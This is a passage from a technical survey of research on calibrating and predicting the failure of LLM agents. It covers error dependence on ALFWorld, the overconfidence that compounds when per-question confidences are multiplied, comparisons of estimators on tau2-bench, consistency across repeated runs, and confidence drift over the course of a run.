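Some of the dependence between steps on ALFWorld came from differences in task difficulty, because an agent tends to do well throughout an easy task and badly throughout a hard one. The correlation was 0.079 across all runs, but 0.035 among attempts at the same task (95% interval 0.002 to 0.067). So errors may make further errors more likely, but by this measure the effect is small.

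The correlation depends heavily on how a correct step is defined. When a step counted as correct only if it brought the agent closer to its goal, the correlation between attempts at the same task rose to 0.395. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.265 under this strict definition and 0.021 under the lenient one, which could be due to chance. Anyone who reports a single correlation between steps therefore needs to explain how they labelled the steps.

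The assumption that failed steps can't be repaired doesn't hold on ALFWorld either. Qwen made at least one labelled error in 201 runs. In 60% of them, the remaining plan later returned to its length before the error, so the agent had undone the damage. But only 10% of the 201 runs succeeded, because repairs used up steps. The overall success rate of 51.4% implies that nearly 70 of the 311 runs without a labelled error also failed. Under the lenient definition, an agent can wander until it runs out of steps without making an error. The figure of 0.622 is therefore not the task success rate, and even a perfect estimate of it would not perfectly predict success.

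### Four questions in a row

The ALFWorld products were calculated from observed success rates, which a user doesn't have during a run. To test stated confidence, Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer unrelated questions in groups of four, which they call chains. A chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The questions were school mathematics problems or trivia, and the model answered each chain either in one conversation or in four separate ones. This gave four conditions, each with 150 chains.

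| Condition | Accuracy per question | ECE per question | Chains fully correct | ECE of the multiplied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one conversation | 78.2% | 0.175 | 42.0% | 0.420 |
| Mathematics, separate conversations | 79.2% | 0.184 | 38.0% | 0.528 |
| Trivia, one conversation | 74.0% | 0.159 | 29.3% | 0.361 |
| Trivia, separate conversations | 73.0% | 0.203 | 28.7% | 0.466 |

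Multiplying the stated confidences raised the ECE from 0.16 to 0.20 per question to 0.36 to 0.53 per chain, because the model was overconfident about each question and multiplication compounded the error. In the first condition, the multiplied confidence averaged 0.84, or about 0.957 per question, while accuracy per question was 0.782. When both per-question figures are multiplied across questions, the gap between them grows from about 0.18 for one question to 0.30 for two and 0.47 for four.

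That condition was also the only one with measurable dependence between errors. The correlation was 0.089, with an interval from 0.023 to 0.159, so it is weak evidence, especially as the researchers ran four such tests without correcting for this. With $c_t$ for the stated confidence, $p_t$ for the accuracy and $R$ for the share of chains fully correct, the error of the product splits into two parts:

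$$\prod_t c_t-R=\Big(\prod_t c_t-\prod_t p_t\Big)-\Big(R-\prod_t p_t\Big).$$

The multiplied confidence averaged 0.840, the product of the accuracies was 0.372, and 42.0% of chains were fully correct. Overconfidence therefore added 0.468 to the estimate. Dependence between steps made chains succeed 4.8 percentage points more often than they would have if the steps were independent, which reduced the total excess to 0.420.

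This explains why the products in the two experiments were wrong in opposite directions. The ALFWorld product was too low because it used true success rates and ignored positive dependence. The product for the chains was too high because it used inflated confidences, and the dependence was far too weak to offset them. The two errors could also cancel, so a multiplied confidence that matches the success rate on one set of tasks may not match it on another.

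The remedy depends on which error dominates. For the chains, a logistic regression on simple summaries of the four confidences, such as their mean and minimum, reduced the ECE to between 0.04 and 0.18 on held-out chains. It did not model dependence, so it mainly corrected the overconfidence. On long runs, correcting each step's confidence would not be enough. With enough labelled runs, fitting an estimator directly to the final outcome, as Holistic Trajectory Calibration does, is probably better. Lin and colleagues did not test that method, SAUP or UProp on their runs. Their chains also understate the dependence to expect between an agent's steps, because no question required the answer to an earlier one.

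### Deciding whether to intervene

Even a perfectly calibrated risk of failure doesn't settle whether someone should step in. That depends on the intervention advantage mentioned earlier, which Lin and colleagues write, for an intervention $i$ and a history $h_t$, as

$$A_i(h_t)=\mathbb E[U\mid \mathrm{do}(i),h_t]-\mathbb E[U\mid \text{continue},h_t],$$

where $U$ is now the value of the outcome, including the cost of intervening.

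Suppose the runs with the wrong file and the misdirected email from the first section each have a 40% risk of failure. As in the ten-task example, a failure costs 10 units and a human check costs 2. If a check would catch the wrong file in time, it saves an expected 4 units, for a net benefit of 2. The email has already been sent, so if nothing can repair the damage, a check wastes 2 units. With these costs, a rule based on risk alone would call for a check in both runs.

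The email needed checking before the agent sent it, whereas with the file, the agent could take another step and see whether the contents made sense. Waiting provides more evidence but is dangerous when the next action can't be undone. A slightly less accurate estimate that arrives before such an action can therefore be more useful than a better one that arrives afterwards.

The benefit of handing over a task also depends on who takes over. If the human is as likely to fail as the agent, the handover wastes time without making success more likely, even when the agent is very likely to fail.

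Measuring the benefit of an intervention is harder than measuring risk, because each run shows what happened with the intervention or without it, but not both. Researchers have to intervene in some runs and leave comparable ones alone. Srinivasan and colleagues did this when they compared restarting coding agents with letting them continue, and they found that the monitors' warnings were rarely worth acting on.

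## August 2026: The same estimators across five models and four tool environments

Most of the agent studies so far use different models, tools and estimators, so when two disagree it is hard to say why. In August 2026, Bouchard and Chauhan applied the same estimators to five models in four tool environments, using one harness. Some estimators worked well in one environment but ranked failures above successes in another.

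### Models, tasks and grading

The five models were OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, and MiniMax's MiniMax-M3. None was among the leading models of 2026. The first environment used 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL-v4), which tests whether a model calls the right functions over several turns of conversation. The other three were the customer-service domains of τ²-bench (114 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks), with GPT-4.1-mini playing the customer.

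A run either passed or failed, and the test depended on the environment. In BFCL-v4, a program compares the function calls and the final response with the expected ones. For airline tasks, a program replays the agent's tool calls in a fresh copy of the database and checks that the final state is exactly right. Telecom tasks have checks on the final state of the customer's service. Retail tasks use the same database check as airline tasks, and for 40 of them GPT-4.1 also decides whether the agent met conditions written in plain language.

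Each model attempted every task once at temperature 0, which makes its choices nearly deterministic. The researchers judged each estimator by how well it predicted whether this reference run succeeded. They then ran each task three more times at temperature 0.7 to measure consistency.

### Extending the estimators to a whole run

Bouchard and Chauhan computed the token-probability scores from only the tokens of each action, which could be a tool call or a message to the customer. They used the product of the token probabilities, its length-normalized version, and a score based on the entropy of the five most likely tokens at each position. To get one number for each run, they took the first action's score, the last action's score, the mean over all actions, or the minimum.

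These rules can rank the same two runs differently. Suppose one run has step scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.35, and another has 0.7 at all four steps. The mean ranks the first run higher, 0.80 to 0.70, and the minimum ranks the second higher, 0.70 to 0.35. The mean probably gives the better ranking if the 0.35 step was only the wording of a closing message, but the minimum gives the better ranking if that step was the choice of which booking to cancel.

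The consistency scores compare the reference run with the three repeats. The simplest asks whether the first action was of the same type, meaning the same tool or a message. Others compare how often the runs used each type of action, or in what order. Action-set consistency compares only which types occurred. If $S$ is the set of action types in the reference run and $S_j$ the set in repeat $j$, then with $m$ repeats,

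$$\mathrm{ASC}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|S\cap S_j|}{|S\cup S_j|}.$$

If one agent looks up an order, cancels it and writes to the customer, and another does the same but exchanges the order instead of cancelling it, they share two of four action types, so their overlap is 0.5. If both agents cancel but choose different orders, the overlap is 1, because the score doesn't include the arguments of the tool calls.

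Two further scores use more than the action types. One uses a small language model to check whether the closing messages contradict each other. For the other, a Gemini model reads the complete transcripts of the reference run and a repeat, and judges whether they reach the same outcome, without seeing the hidden task instructions or the grade. The confidence is the share of repeats judged to reach the same outcome.

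For self-assessment, the model reads the transcript once, up to the agent's last action, along with the rules and tool descriptions. It then gives either P(True) or a verbalized confidence.

### Changing the combining rule can reverse the ranking

In the reversal mentioned in the first section, the AUROC for Qwen3.5-9B on telecom fell from 0.725 with the mean to 0.228 with the first action. The AUROC values in the table show that length normalization can matter as much as the rule, and that the same rule can have opposite effects on one model in two environments.

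| Combining rule | Qwen3.5-9B, telecom: plain product | Qwen3.5-9B, telecom: normalized | gpt-4o-mini, telecom: normalized | gpt-4o-mini, retail: normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Last action | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

For Qwen3.5-9B, averaging helped only with the plain product, which is close to zero for any long message. The mean may therefore have reflected the share of the agent's turns that were short tool calls, which was about 37% in successful telecom runs and 28% in failed ones. If so, the score of 0.73 has little to do with how certain the model was.

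Run length may partly explain the results for the minimum, which tends to fall in longer runs because they have more chances of a low score. On retail, gpt-4o-mini's failed runs averaged 15.7 turns, compared with 11.1 for its successful runs. On telecom, failed runs were slightly shorter, averaging 14.1 turns compared with 16.1. The minimum ranked runs well on retail and backwards on telecom, as expected if it partly measured length.

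Across all the models and environments, 91 of the 240 AUROC values for token-probability scores were below 0.5. If the scores had no skill, about half the values would be below 0.5 by chance, but only about six would have their whole 95% interval below it. There were 21 such cases, 15 of them on telecom and 5 on airline. The 240 values are not independent, because many come from the same runs, but some of the reversals are probably real.

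Choosing a better rule wouldn't have solved the problem. On the three τ²-bench domains, the best single combination of score and rule had an average AUROC of 0.53. Picking the best combination for each model and domain in hindsight raised the average only to 0.62. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried weighting the steps similarly to SAUP, but the best average AUROC was 0.43. This wasn't a full test of SAUP, because their runs had no separately recorded thoughts or labelled steps.

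In Bouchard and Chauhan's test, the mean normalized score for Qwen3.5-9B had an AUROC of 0.34 on airline and 0.60 on retail. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite pattern for the same model and benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.64 on airline and 0.37 on retail. It used a similar score, the model's average certainty about each token. The studies differed in the exact score and in other details of the setup. A token-probability score validated for one model and domain may therefore still fail after a change of harness.

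Oh and colleagues obtained better results by comparing two versions of a model, one before and one after reinforcement learning. With $\pi$ for the trained version's probability of a token $a$ after the text $s$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the earlier version's probability, each token's score is

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

A tool call can have a low probability because its text is unusual. The ratio corrects for this because the earlier version also gives unusual text a low probability. The AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.87 for four models on airline and retail. The researchers chose the combining rule that worked best for each task, which favours their method, but they report that a single fixed rule also did better than the other scores. The method needs both versions of the model, and companies rarely release the earlier one.

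The rule also matters less when the step scores contain more information. *GRUET* (Liang, Hu and Zhang, 2026) sampled 14 alternative chains of reasoning at every turn, merged steps with the same meaning into a graph, and treated many uncertain branches as a sign of doubt. For Qwen3.5 models repairing software in SWE-bench Verified, the average AUROC was 0.55 for the first turn, 0.60 for the last and 0.70 for the mean over all turns. The rules still differed, but none reversed the ranking. A run of 40 turns requires 560 extra samples.

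### Self-assessment works on function calls but not on airline bookings

P(True) needs no combining rule when the model reads the whole transcript at once. It was the most dependable estimator on BFCL-v4, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85, but its AUROC on the airline tasks ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Each cell shows the success rate of the reference runs, followed by the AUROC of P(True).

| Model | BFCL-v4 | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
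|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 54% / 0.77 | 37% / 0.71 | 24% / 0.40 | 11% / 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5% / 0.75 | 45% / 0.59 | 52% / 0.55 | 25% / 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% / 0.82 | 16% / 0.67 | 20% / 0.23 | 11% / 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65% / 0.75 | 68% / 0.62 | 74% / 0.36 | 80% / 0.66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 49% / 0.85 | 55% / 0.66 | 74% / 0.66 | 61% / 0.73 |

A model could do well on the airline tasks and still assess its own runs poorly. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both succeeded 74% of the time, but P(True) scored 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.66 for MiniMax-M3. These scores are imprecise because each model failed only 13 tasks, and the interval for MiniMax-M3 runs from 0.44 to 0.87.

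The airline transcripts may be hard to judge. In the study by Oh and colleagues, a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read transcripts from four smaller models and scored between 0.66 and 0.90 on retail but only between 0.52 and 0.73 on airline. One possible reason is that airline rules sometimes require the agent to refuse a request, such as cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify. A run that breaks the rule can then look more successful than one that follows it.

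The more capable models were also underconfident, unlike most of the agents in earlier sections. MiniMax-M3's P(True) had an ECE of 0.56 on airline. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the failure rate, which was 0.26, so underconfidence must account for at least 0.30. By the same reasoning, underconfidence accounts for at least 0.23 of Qwen3.5-9B's ECE of 0.43 on telecom.

The prompt may have contributed to this, because it tells the model to count partial completion, wrong arguments and skipped confirmations as failure, and the transcript stops before the customer can confirm that the problem is solved. The outside assessors in the February coding study also gave low confidence to unfinished work. An assessor that gives low confidence looks well calibrated when the agent nearly always fails. This may be why gpt-4o-mini's verbalized confidence had an ECE of only 0.05 on telecom,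 where it solved 11% of the tasks.

Asking for P(True) at every turn and averaging the answers seems to work badly. Liang and colleagues did this for nine models on five coding benchmarks and found an average AUROC of 0.501. Their tasks were different, so the comparison isn't exact. An answer about one turn may not be much use for predicting whether the whole run will succeed.

### Agreement between runs, and agreement on the same failure

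In the airline environment, the best consistency score had a higher AUROC than the best self-assessment score for all five models. The gap was clearly larger than chance would explain only for Qwen3.5-9B, where the outcome judge scored 0.868 and verbalized confidence scored 0.430.

First-action consistency was nearly useless on τ²-bench because almost every run opens with a message to the customer. Action-set consistency was much better but still unreliable. In the airline domain, it ranged from 0.82 for gpt-oss-20b to 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B, which failed all four attempts on 31 of the 50 tasks.

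The outcome judge had its worst result, 0.342, for gpt-4o-mini on telecom. Bouchard and Chauhan attribute this to the low success rate, which meant the judge was mostly comparing failed runs with each other. Across all three τ²-bench domains, the judge considered two successful runs equivalent 95% of the time, two failed runs 40% of the time, and a successful and a failed run 22% of the time. When most runs fail, a failed run can therefore be ranked above a successful one.

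Suppose that all tasks are equally hard and a repeat succeeds with probability $s$. The expected agreement is then

$$0.95s+0.22(1-s)\ \text{ for a successful reference run,}\qquad 0.22s+0.40(1-s)\ \text{ for a failed one.}$$

Successful and failed runs have the same expected agreement when the success rate $s$ is about 0.20. At a success rate of 11%, the expected agreement is 0.30 for a successful run and 0.38 for a failed one. A rare success looks less reliable than a failure because most of its repeats fail.

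In practice, tasks differ in difficulty. If a model's few successes all come from easy tasks that it solves every time, agreement will still rank those successes above the failures. This may explain why a low success rate didn't affect every model equally. Qwen2.5-7B also solved 11% of the telecom tasks, but action-set consistency scored 0.72 for it and 0.38 for gpt-4o-mini.

### How much the comparison can support

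The samples are too small to support most rankings of one estimator over another. Airline has only 50 tasks. Eight of the 20 combinations of model and environment had fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures, and their 95% intervals typically extend 0.17 on either side of the estimate. In the other twelve, the intervals typically extend about 0.10.

Bouchard and Chauhan also report an average AUROC for each family of estimators: 0.628 for token probabilities, 0.691 for self-assessment, 0.705 for comparing actions, 0.603 for comparing closing messages and 0.686 for the outcome judge. For the first three families, these averages use the best estimator in each combination of model and environment, which nobody can know in advance. This raises the token-probability average substantially, because there are a dozen scores to choose from. Even if twelve unrelated scores had no skill, sampling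 error of this size would give the best of them an average of about 0.6. The judge's average isn't inflated in this way, because that family contains only one estimator.

As a baseline that needs no extra computation, the researchers measured how well the number of turns predicted success, assuming that shorter runs are more likely to succeed. Its AUROC averaged 0.66 over the fifteen combinations of model and τ²-bench domain, compared with 0.68 for the outcome judge, which requires three extra runs, and 0.59 for P(True). In the airline domain alone, the number of turns did slightly better than the judge, at 0.71 compared with 0.69. The paper doesn't test whether any estimator improves predictions when the number of turns is already known.

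The judge seems accurate where its answers can be checked. Across 1,365 pairs of runs, 88% of the pairs it labeled equivalent were equivalent, and it identified 93% of the equivalent pairs. A larger Gemini model agreed with it on 91% of the airline pairs. But the 1,365 pairs include none in which both runs failed, because the database check can't show whether two failures are alike. Pairs of failures matter most when an agent rarely succeeds.

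The labels and the simulated customer add more uncertainty. GPT-4.1, which helped grade some of the retail tasks, is from the same model family as the customer and one of the agents. The customer can also cause the agent to fail by giving wrong information. Its replies depend on what the agent writes, so a repeated run may differ partly because of the customer.

To remove the customer's influence, the researchers took gpt-4o-mini's recorded airline runs and sampled the agent's next action five times at each of 647 points, without executing any of the sampled actions. Agreement on the next action predicted success with an AUROC of at most 0.588. This doesn't establish how much the customer contributed, because sampling one action at a time also misses mistakes that build up or that the agent later repairs.

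### Text actions and native tool calls

Most deployed agents use native tool calling, in which the model returns a structured call through the provider's interface. Bouchard and Chauhan had their agents write actions as ordinary text instead, because native calls often don't expose comparable token probabilities. Their token-probability results therefore apply to a format that few companies use.

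The retail tasks were repeated with gpt-4o-mini and native tool calls to check whether the interface affected the consistency scores. The agent succeeded on 40.4% of the tasks, compared with 36.8% using text, a difference that chance could explain. The outcome judge scored 0.761 with native calls and 0.759 with text, and a score based on the order of actions also hardly changed. Comparing the closing messages worked slightly less well with native calls, scoring 0.716 compared with 0.762 with text.

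This comparison covers one model and one environment. Qwen3.5-9B rarely produced a usable native call, so comparing results on that model would have measured its compatibility with native calling more than its confidence.

Sampling may also be less useful for a single function call than for a whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) found that semantic entropy and similar methods had no clear advantage over simpler scores that need only one sample.

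### 8,000 runs of a search agent

Three repeats give only a rough measure of consistency. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) used ten runs per question for each of four models on 200 HotpotQA questions, or 8,000 runs in total. The ReAct agent could search for titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3.

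All four models were more accurate on the questions they approached consistently. When the ten runs followed at most two different sequences, accuracy was between 82% and 87%. With four or more sequences, it was between 41% and 65%. The best consistency measure for each model predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.62 for Claude, 0.69 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Llama and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Much of this gap reflects the difficulty of the questions. On the 132 questions that the models usually got right, the gap in accuracy between questions answered consistently and inconsistently shrank from 45 to 17 percentage points for Gemini, from 33 to 7 for GPT-5 and from 18 to 11 for Llama. For Claude, it disappeared. Consistency is still just as useful to someone deciding whether to accept an answer, because they don't know beforehand how difficult the question is.

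Mehta found that declining to answer when runs disagree is better than taking a majority vote. A majority vote of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% to 88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, from between 74% and 82%, but the agents then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. For Gemini, the same rule raised accuracy by only about 1 point.

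Errors that the agent repeats limit the gains. Claude, the most consistent model, took a consistent approach to about 61% of the questions that its majority vote got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama. A more consistent model may therefore make fewer errors, but this method misses a larger share of those that remain.

Some of the repeated errors were grading errors, such as marking "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the stored answer was "Pasek & Paul". Such errors made up about 30% of the consistent wrong answers on the hardest questions. The grading was otherwise lenient, accepting any answer that contained the stored one or was contained in it. With exact matching, Claude's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 43.6%, though Mehta reports that accuracy was still higher on questions with consistent answers.

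Verbalized confidence did badly in this study. On 100 of the questions, its AUROC was 0.52 for Claude, 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for Llama, compared with 0.65, 0.73 and 0.74 for consistency over five runs. Combining the two didn't help.

### Which differences between runs matter

Two runs may call the same tools with different arguments, and it isn't obvious whether that should count as disagreement. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models with native tool calls ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Pairs of runs were more alike in the order of their tools (0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1) than in their arguments (0.69).

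Only agreement on the order of tools predicted success. When agreement was high, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was low. Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments are harmless, since a search for "alice" may find the same person as a search for "Alice". But the link between tool order and success comes partly from the grading, because a run failed if it didn't call every required tool, and leaving out a tool also changes the order.

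In other environments, the arguments matter more. In October, *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several consistency scores on GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. The models worked on the household tasks of ALFWorld, in the simulated shop WebShop, and in AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday apps. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and environment, comparing arguments gave an AUROC of 0.729, and comparing the order of tools gave 0.674.

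Bouchard and Chauhan's action-set consistency averaged 0.680 in this test and scored exactly 0.500 for every model on WebShop. This would happen if all the runs there used the same few types of action, such as searching and clicking, because the consistency value would then always be 1, whatever the agent bought. On AppWorld, where agents call around 200 different functions, the estimator scored between 0.72 and 0.88.

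Ma and colleagues propose comparing actions only when the agents are in the same situation. Their method merges identical situations from ten runs into a graph and calculates the fraction of pairs of runs that chose the same action in each situation. In one ALFWorld task, five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 pairs, 20 agreed, which gives a score of 0.44. Later, all ten runs reached the same place and took the same actions, so the score there was 1.

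The average over the whole run, with more weight on situations that many runs reached, had a mean AUROC of 0.811. Ignoring the arguments lowered it to 0.794. In ALFWorld, "go to" made up 41% to 60% of steps, so most decisions look identical without the destination. In AppWorld, ignoring the arguments made almost no difference because function names already distinguish most decisions.

Verbalized confidence averaged 0.769 in this study, better than all the older consistency scores. This contradicts Mehta's result, but Ma and colleagues predicted whether a model would succeed in at least half of ten runs, while Mehta predicted whether the majority answer was right.

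Results also varied by environment. Verbalized confidence scored between 0.83 and 0.89 on ALFWorld, where failed runs usually go on until they reach the step limit, so the transcript makes the failure obvious. It scored between 0.63 and 0.67 on WebShop, where a purchase completes normally even if the agent buys the wrong product. A wrong HotpotQA answer or airline booking can look just as normal, which may be why self-assessment failed on those tasks too.

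## September 2026: How confidence goes wrong as a run gets longer

An agent that is too doubtful at the start of its runs and too confident at the end can look well calibrated on average. To test for this, Lin and colleagues had agents estimate at every step how likely the run was to succeed. In all four combinations of model and task, the estimates were much too high late in the run.

### Scoring a forecast at every step

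The short task used 300 HotpotQA questions. A ReAct agent based on Qwen2.5-32B had at most six steps to look up articles by title and submit an answer. At each step it gave its confidence in the current action and, separately, the probability that its final answer would be right. The researchers repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro. For longer runs, they used the ALFWorld experiment described earlier, with 512 runs from Qwen3.5-9B, 416 from Llama-3.1-8B and a limit of 50 steps.

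They score the forecasts with a checkpoint ECE, which treats every step of every run as a checkpoint. Let $c_{j,t}$ be the forecast of run $j$ at step $t$, and $Y_j$ the outcome of that run. After sorting all $n$ checkpoints into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence,

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{checkpoint}}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\left|\frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{(j,t)\in B_m}\big(c_{j,t}-Y_j\big)\right|.$$

This is the usual expected calibration error (ECE), except that each run counts once for every step in it. It requires only the final outcome of each run, so nobody has to label individual steps. But a run of 50 steps has ten times the weight of a run of five, and its 50 forecasts are not independent tests because they share a single outcome.

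Forecasts that are too low at one step and too high at another can land in the same bin and cancel. The researchers therefore also report the signed gap at each step, which is the mean forecast minus the success rate of the runs that got that far:

$$g(t)=\bar c_t-\bar Y_t.$$

### Early doubt cancels late overconfidence

Qwen2.5-32B answered 65.7% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and had a checkpoint ECE of 0.125. The table breaks down its forecasts by step. The last row is for the same forecasts after recalibration, which is discussed below.

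| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the step | 300 | 299 | 256 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
| Mean forecast | 0.490 | 0.634 | 0.842 | 0.624 | 0.559 | 0.453 |
| Success rate of those runs | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.345 | 0.276 | 0.133 |
| Signed gap | −0.166 | −0.025 | +0.163 | +0.278 | +0.283 | +0.320 |
| Gap after recalibration | −0.072 | −0.027 | +0.014 | +0.263 | +0.316 | +0.414 |

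The agent started out too doubtful and ended up far too confident. Its mean forecast was 0.096 below the success rate over the first two steps and 0.286 above it over the last three. These errors offset each other in the overall averages, so the mean forecast across all 954 checkpoints was 0.64, close to the success rate of 0.63. Only 15 runs reached step 6, but the drift doesn't depend on them. The forecast rose relative to the success rate in all 5,000 resamples of the runs.

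The next table compares the four configurations. "Early" means the first ten steps on ALFWorld and "late" means the last ten.

| Task and model | Success rate | Checkpoint ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
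| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

Gemini succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions, but its checkpoint ECE was twice as large. The comparison makes Qwen look slightly better than it should, because some of Qwen's errors cancelled out, while Gemini was overconfident at every step. Gemini's overconfidence late in runs was measured on only 13 checkpoints, since its runs averaged 2.7 steps.

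These configurations differ in several ways at once, so the table can't show that longer tasks cause worse calibration. The long runs all come from fairly small models in one simulated environment, and the only frontier model did the short task. The Llama results are also missing three of their 16 batches, because the researchers lost a whole batch of 32 runs whenever one call to ALFWorld's planner took more than two minutes.

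### Rising confidence and disappearing successes

The gap between an agent's confidence and its success rate can grow over a run for two different reasons. Suppose an agent starts 100 runs, 60 of which will succeed, and gives each a probability of success of 0.6 at the first step. If all 100 are still going at step 10 and the agent now gives each 0.9, the gap is +0.3 because the agent has become too confident.

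Now suppose the agent repeats a forecast of 0.6 at every step. By step 10, 50 runs have finished, and 45 of those succeeded. Only 15 of the 50 runs still going (30%) will succeed, so the gap is again +0.3, although no forecast has changed. The agent is overconfident because it ignores that runs still going at step 10 are less likely to succeed.

Between two steps $t$ and $t'$, the change in the gap splits into a change in forecasts and a change in success rates:

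$$g(t')-g(t)=\big(\bar c_{t'}-\bar c_t\big)+\big(\bar Y_t-\bar Y_{t'}\big).$$

A run has the same outcome at all its checkpoints, so the success rate can change between checkpoints only because some runs have ended. The mean forecast can also change because the agent has revised its forecasts.

The same problem affects estimates of how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Some analysts had inferred from curves of success against task length that the risk declines as the agent works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curves. Telling the two explanations apart requires other data, such as repeated runs of the same task or outcomes at a fixed point within it.

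On HotpotQA, the two causes acted at different times. Between steps 1 and 3, the mean forecast rose from 0.49 to 0.84 while the success rate hardly changed. Much of this rise was a real increase in confidence. Only one run ended after the first step and 43 after the second. Even if the agent had forecast zero for those 43 runs at step 2, the other 256 would have averaged at most 0.74 at that step, and they averaged 0.84 at step 3.

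After step 3, the main cause of overconfidence was that successful runs ended and dropped out of the sample. The 201 runs that ended at step 3 had a success rate of 77%, and the 55 that continued had a success rate of 35%. Between steps 3 and 6, the mean forecast fell from 0.84 to 0.45, but the success rate fell further, from 0.68 to 0.13, so the agent was most overconfident at step 6, when its forecasts were lowest.

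On ALFWorld, a run ends early only when the agent completes the task, so a large share of the successful runs was bound to drop out before the later steps. The reported run lengths imply that failed runs used all 50 steps, while successful ones took about 18 steps for Qwen and 13 for Llama. By step 20, the share of unfinished runs that would eventually succeed had therefore fallen from 51% to about 28% for Qwen and from 32% to about 9% for Llama. A Qwen agent that correctly estimated its chance of success at the start and kept repeating that estimate would have been overconfident by 23 percentage points at step 20.

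This could account for nearly all of Qwen's drift, but not for Llama's. Llama's gap grew by 0.530, and its success rate could have fallen by at most 0.317, so forecasts in the late steps must have been at least 0.21 higher than in the early ones. Either Llama became more confident as it worked, or the runs that went on to fail had higher forecasts from the beginning, but the published averages don't show which.

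*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports that an untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent on ALFWorld had a mean confidence of 0.477 over the first three steps and 0.475 over all steps. Confidence was nearly flat even though successful runs supplied 20.1% of the checkpoints in the first three steps and only 5.7% of all checkpoints.

### Following the same runs to the end

Measuring progress as a percentage of each run removes the effect of disappearing runs, because every run is then present at every point. *Last Step Matters* did this with five open-weight models on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam, with up to 80 tool calls per run. The success rate was 31%. Mean confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, so overconfidence shrank from 46 percentage points to 34.

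This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Lin and colleagues, because a checkpoint at step 40 includes only runs that lasted that long, while a checkpoint at 100% also includes quick successes. The choice of checkpoints can even reverse the direction of the error. When Lin and colleagues divided each HotpotQA run into quarters, Qwen2.5-32B was overconfident in the first quarter instead of underconfident. A three-step run reaches its first checkpoint a third of the way through, so the first quarter included only the 55 longer runs, most of which failed.

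In *Last Step Matters*, the ranking also improved very late. The AUROC of stated confidence averaged about 0.60 halfway through the run and was still below 0.70 at 90% of the run, then jumped to 0.85 at the end. The proposed explanation is that search agents often abandon one line of inquiry for another. On BrowseComp, agents explicitly changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average, so a forecast made halfway often concerned a lead that the agent later dropped. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last change of direction and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within the next five steps.

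That explanation is plausible, though the last forecast is also easier to make because the answer is finished. Results from command-line tasks give the explanation some support. In those tasks, an agent's actions change files, and the agents switched direction less often. Halfway through, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. By contrast, the outside assessors that Kaddour and colleagues tested on coding runs were about equally confident in successes and failures.

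For search agents, the practical advice is to wait for an answer before acting on low confidence. Restarting after a low-confidence answer gave higher accuracy than pausing to reflect whenever confidence dropped during the run, with a similar number of steps. This held for both models and all three benchmarks in the comparison.

### A forecast from the step number alone

If long runs usually fail, a monitor could forecast failure by counting the agent's steps and ignoring what it says. Lin and colleagues built such a forecast with a logistic regression that uses only the step number. They fitted it on some runs and tested it on others. Each cell in the table gives the checkpoint ECE, the Brier score and the AUROC.

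| Task and model | Stated forecast | Stated forecast, recalibrated | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 / 0.251 / 0.591 | 0.028 / 0.229 / 0.588 | 0.046 / 0.228 / 0.562 |
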